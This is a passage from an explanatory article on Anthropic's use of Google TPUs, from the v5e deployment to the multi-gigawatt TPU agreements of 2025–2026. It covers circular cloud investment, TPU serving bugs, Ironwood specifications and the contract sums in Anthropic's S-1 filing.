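In their January 2025 report, FTC staff looked at the commercial terms more broadly and found signs that cloud companies linked their investments to their partners' cloud spending. They also found some of the reasoning behind the deals. One unnamed company listed the opportunity to win a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership. One company also noted that it had little to lose by building computers for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money. Any of the three cloud companies in the study could have written these documents, so they are evidence about this kind of deal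 more than about Google's contract with Anthropic.

### Investment that returns as cloud spending

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for a pattern in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer, the developer spends much of the money renting the investor's computers, and the investor records the rent as revenue while keeping its stake. Five days before the v5e release, the Wall Street Journal ran an article on the subject, stating in its headline that the technology companies were getting "just as much back". RightsTech's *Tech Giants Spend Billions on AI Startups* (2023) summarised the article.

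The reported figures roughly supported the headline in Anthropic's case. Google and Amazon had together invested or promised up to $6.55 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $7 billion with them. Google accounted for $2.55 billion of the investment total, and Anthropic was to spend at least $3 billion with Google over four years.

This raises two main concerns. An investor can make demand for its cloud look stronger than it is, because it supplied part of the money being spent on it. A developer may also accept a longer or larger spending commitment than it would if it could get computing and capital separately, a possibility FTC staff raised.

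The first worry is easy to overstate in this case. The revenue was not all profit, because Google had to supply computing to earn it. Anthropic would have needed the computing anyway, and because its commitments were larger than the investments, it needed money from customers or other investors to meet them and pay its staff. Still, $3 billion of contracted spending from a company that Google partly owned was weaker evidence of demand than the same contract with an unrelated customer would have been. The concern has grown with the size of the deals. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) raised it again when Google committed $10 billion more, with up to $30 billion to follow.

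Cloud revenue also turned out to be a small part of what the investors gained. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported that Amazon could convert the notes it bought in 2023 and 2024 into shares at fixed prices of roughly $2.09 and $5.05. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put the two companies' stakes at over $300 billion at that price. Much of that value came from later investments and from growth that nobody could count on in 2023, but it shows that the stakes were worth having even without the cloud revenue.

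On the second worry, Anthropic's main defence was that it kept several suppliers. Amodei told Bloomberg that the company was taking a "multi-cloud" approach, and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that large companies always want more than one cloud. The CMA's findings support them. A second supplier does not stop investment money from returning as revenue, but it makes it harder for either investor to dictate terms.

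The FTC staff pointed out that changing suppliers can still be expensive. A developer that relies on a chip available from only one cloud also has to change its chip software when it leaves that cloud. To show how slow a move can be, the staff cited changes to OpenAI's public code suggesting that OpenAI was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership. Anthropic was in a better position than most developers because it already ran both GPUs and TPUs and was about to add Amazon's chips, though it had to maintain software for all of them.

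Google's stake makes Anthropic's praise for TPUs less independent than an ordinary customer's. But the contract also covered Nvidia's chips, so Anthropic could probably have met its spending commitment without renting v5e chips.

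## From TPU v5e to multi-gigawatt supply agreements, 2024 to 2026

### TPU use in 2024 and 2025

There is little public evidence about Anthropic's TPU use for most of the two years after the v5e announcement. Semafor reported in 2025 that Anthropic had trained earlier versions of Claude on Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, but it did not say which generation of TPU. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who collects Anthropic's technical disclosures, notes that the company runs its serving systems with Kubernetes. This doesn't show whether Anthropic kept the large GKE cluster that Google described in 2023, because GKE is Google's version of Kubernetes and the software also runs on other clouds.

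The best evidence of Anthropic's TPU use in this period is its engineering report *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Users had complained in August and early September 2025 that Claude's answers had become worse, and the report traced the problem to three bugs, two of them on TPU servers. One TPU bug was a faulty setting that sometimes made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which were then among Anthropic's newest models. The other was a compiler fault that affected the older Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

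Anthropic was therefore using TPUs to serve much of its model range, at least to its direct customers. Neither TPU fault affected people who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

### One model on several kinds of chip

The compiler fault occurred in the last step of generating a token. Claude calculates a probability for every token it could write next, discards the very unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. The most likely token should always remain, but on TPUs it was sometimes dropped.

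Part of the cause was rounding. Claude calculates these probabilities in bf16, while a TPU's vector unit works natively in fp32, a more precise format with four bytes per number. Google's XLA compiler converts some operations to fp32 to make them faster, so two steps of one calculation can use different precision. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400, which both round to about 0.4004 in bf16. If one step finds the maximum in fp32 and sets a cut-off at 0.401, and the next step compares the rounded values with it, both tokens fall below the cut-off and are excluded.

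Anthropic added a workaround for missing tokens in December 2024, so it was already serving Claude on TPUs by then. In late August 2025 its engineers believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug. Sorting all the tokens is slow when a model is spread across tens of chips, so the engineers had used a fast, approximate search for the most likely ones. The search should have made mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but for some batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic switched to an exact search, moved more of the calculation to fp32 and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

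Amazon's and Nvidia's chips have their own compilers and quirks, so a company that serves a model on both of them and on TPUs has to tune and test it for each. Anthropic's tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company promised to test quality continuously on the systems that serve users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility was worth the drawbacks for development speed and customers. The remaining bug, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, was a routing error that using a single kind of chip would not have prevented.

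### The October 2025 agreement

On 23 October 2025, Anthropic and Google announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs. They valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars" and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. That is more than a kilowatt per chip, presumably including servers and cooling.

Google Cloud said that Anthropic chose TPUs for their price-performance and efficiency, and because of its "existing experience in training and serving its models with TPUs". Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* put more weight on demand, citing more than 300,000 business customers and nearly sevenfold growth in the number of large accounts in a year. It also said Amazon remained Anthropic's primary training partner and cloud provider. Neither company mentioned v5e.

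According to *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), Anthropic would buy 400,000 of the million chips from Broadcom as finished racks worth about $10 billion, and rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for an estimated $42 billion. That is about $25,000 per purchased chip and $70,000 per rented one, but the rental price also covers buildings, electricity and operation. The cloud company Fluidstack would install and maintain the purchased racks, and Google promised to cover Fluidstack's data-centre rent if Fluidstack couldn't pay.

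The total of $52 billion is consistent with the companies' "tens of billions", and the rental estimate is consistent with a $49 billion rise in Google Cloud's backlog of signed contracts that quarter. The exact split is less certain because neither company gave one in October. Anthropic also seems to have leased at least some of the Broadcom chips instead of buying them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged for a separate company, which buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put the debt at about $35 billion and reported that Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of it.

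### From v5e to Ironwood

The chips in the October agreement were Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation. The Ironwood figures below come from Jouppi and colleagues, except those in the last two rows, which were calculated by multiplying up the figures for single chips and links.

| | TPU v5e (2023) | Ironwood (2025) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in bf16, trillion operations per second | 197 | 2,307 | 12 |
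| HBM per chip, GB | 16 | 192 | 12 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB per second | about 820 | 7,300 | 9 |
| Chips in the largest pod | 256 | 9,216 | 36 |
| ICI bandwidth per chip, one way, GB per second | 200 | 600 | 3 |
| Peak of a full pod in bf16, billion billion operations per second | 0.05 | 21.3 | about 420 |

One Ironwood chip can replace a whole v5e host for serving. The hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model with int8 weights needed eight v5e chips, which took at least 10.7 milliseconds to read the weights for each token. One Ironwood chip can hold the same weights with over 120 GB to spare and read them in about 9.6 milliseconds.

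The difference is larger for training. The 50,944 v5e chips in Google's November 2023 demonstration together had less than half the peak bf16 throughput of one Ironwood pod. They were also spread over 199 pods, whereas dedicated links connect all the chips in an Ironwood pod.

The Ironwood chips in Anthropic's big order are also a different kind of product from the low-cost chip it had adopted in 2023. Patel and colleagues describe Trillium, the generation before Ironwood, as the last of the "e", or light, chips. But the software carried over. Jouppi and colleagues write that the basic design has stayed stable from TPU v2 to Ironwood, which makes it easier to adapt programs and models to each new generation.

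### The agreements of 2026

On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Google and Broadcom would supply it with several gigawatts of next-generation TPUs, with the first due in 2027. Tom's Hardware, citing a Broadcom filing, put the figure at 3.5 gigawatts. This capacity was in addition to the gigawatt due in 2026, and Anthropic's use of it depended on the company's continued commercial performance. ITPro asked Anthropic whether the chips would be Ironwood or a later model but got no reply (*Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*).

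Google had also signed a new investment agreement with Anthropic in March. Press reports in April put it at $10 billion, with up to $30 billion to follow. *Why Anthropic Is Switching From GPUs to TPUs and Trainium*, by Architects' Tech Alliance, also reported a pledge of five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years. The figure is plausible, but the article is a weak source because it credits TPUs with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt of GPUs, which looks like a garbled version of Google's claims for its first TPU in 2016.

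Anthropic gave firmer numbers in its S-1, the registration statement that a company must file to sell shares to the US public and that describes its large contracts. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, summarised the amended version of 2 November. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and pay any shortfall. That averages $16.5 billion a year, about 22 times the $750 million a year of the contract reported in 2023. The first public version, a week earlier, had put the minimum at $114.5 billion. The increase is probably because the companies were still amending the contract in October.

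Zinner (2026) noted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU capacity, from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices and how much capacity arrives, and leaves this sum out of its table of obligations.

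Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom combines a TPU lease with a loan to help fund it. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic had committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, gave $161.2 billion for Broadcom equipment leases in the version published on 26 October.

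The loan consists of convertible notes that Anthropic can use only to pay the rent, so Broadcom in effect accepts notes instead of cash for part of it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, and that Broadcom adds the accrued interest to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years if Anthropic neither repaid it nor converted it into shares. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's double role as supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest".

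Several of the published sums overlap, so adding them all together would count some money twice.

| | Sum | Relation to the other sums |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending with Google, 2026 to 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | Replaces the earlier $114.5 billion |
| Further TPU capacity, 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | On top of the Google minimum; only partly payable to Google |
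| Broadcom equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Probably includes the $125.2 billion lease |
| Broadcom loan | Up to $42 billion | Pays part of the lease |
| Debt of the TPU leasing company | About $35 billion | Owed by the leasing company, which Anthropic pays in rent |
| Google's investment | Up to $40 billion | Goes from Google to Anthropic |

Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) repeated a report by The Information that Anthropic had committed to spend $200 billion with Google Cloud over five years. Zinner declined to treat the S-1 as a correction, since the two figures may cover different agreements. The $200 billion falls between the minimum alone and the minimum plus the later TPU capacity, so it may include part of that capacity.

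The size of Google's investment is also slightly unclear. According to Zinner's reading of the first filing, Google had bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and Anthropic could request up to $20 billion more until December 2030, for a total of $30 billion rather than $40 billion. Rijo reports from the exhibits that $30 billion of funding is tied to revenue targets, which is closer to the April reports. Neither writer explains the difference.

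Anthropic's share sale closed on 20 November at $83 per share, a day after trading began. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, had estimated a price of $70 to $78. Google, Broadcom and five other companies bought non-voting shares for a total of $26.0 billion in a private sale, also at $83 per share, according to Anthropic (2026), which did not say how much each had bought. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) had reported that Google could buy up to $10 billion of shares in the private sale, and that any purchase would reduce the money available under its separate financing facility. Google's purchase therefore probably used part of the investment it had already promised.

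### How much the later agreements owe to 2023

The companies' own statements are the most direct evidence linking Anthropic's early TPU use to the later agreements. Google named Anthropic's experience with TPUs as a reason for the October 2025 agreement and traced the relationship back to the 2023 partnership. Anthropic wrote that the April 2026 agreement built on the October one. A technical link is also plausible, because engineers who had learned to run Claude efficiently on v5e could use much of that knowledge on later TPUs.

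But v5e was only one source of that experience. Anthropic was already running TPUs before it deployed v5e at scale. Patel and colleagues also stress Anthropic's hires, including former DeepMind staff who knew TPUs and former Google compiler experts. With those engineers, Anthropic could probably have moved to Ironwood even if it had skipped v5e.

Investment and cloud spending were linked again in 2026. Anthropic signed both the new Google contract and the investment agreement in March, and some of Google's further investment depends on conditions in Anthropic's computing agreements with other companies. Patel and colleagues think Google invested, and accepted non-voting shares, to spread TPUs beyond its own business. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* cited reports that Google was presenting Anthropic as its flagship outside customer for the chips.

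Google's rivals made the same kind of deal, however. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares in 2026 and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps that depend on computing capacity. Microsoft and Nvidia together offered up to $15 billion alongside a $30 billion agreement for Microsoft's cloud, as Converge Digest noted. Pairing investments with cloud contracts therefore reflects how AI companies pay for computing much more than anything about v5e. Google's investment also covers a smaller part of the bill than it did in 2023. The cloud contract was then about one and a half times the $2 billion note, whereas the 2026 minimum is three times the most Google has offered to invest.

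Demand better explains the size of the agreements. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April 2026, and it bought capacity from almost everyone who could supply it. It committed at least $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and up to $120.5 billion to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, though either side can cancel the SpaceXAI agreements from early 2027.

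When Google announced the v5e deployment, Anthropic had only just agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips. Two years later, SemiAnalysis expected the largest Trainium campus to hold just under a million of them. Anthropic reached a similar scale on a chip it had much less experience with, so it can't have needed a long history with TPUs to make a deal of this size.

These contracts reflect the demand Anthropic expects as well as the demand it has. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the money whatever happens, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

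TPUs were probably the largest single part of Anthropic's plans, and demand doesn't explain why their share was so large. In the first public filing, the Google minimum and the Broadcom leases came to about $276 billion, over a third of Kahn's upper total of $750 billion. Rijo put the agreements for Nvidia-based capacity at up to about $206 billion. The comparison is rough because Google also rents out other companies' chips.

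Price is one likely reason. Patel and colleagues estimated that renting an Ironwood chip from Google could cost up to 30% less per hour than renting Nvidia's GB200. Experience is another, because a lab without working TPU software would have struggled to put a million of the chips to use quickly. The v5e deployment probably gave Anthropic some of that experience and made it easier to choose TPUs when it needed far more computing.
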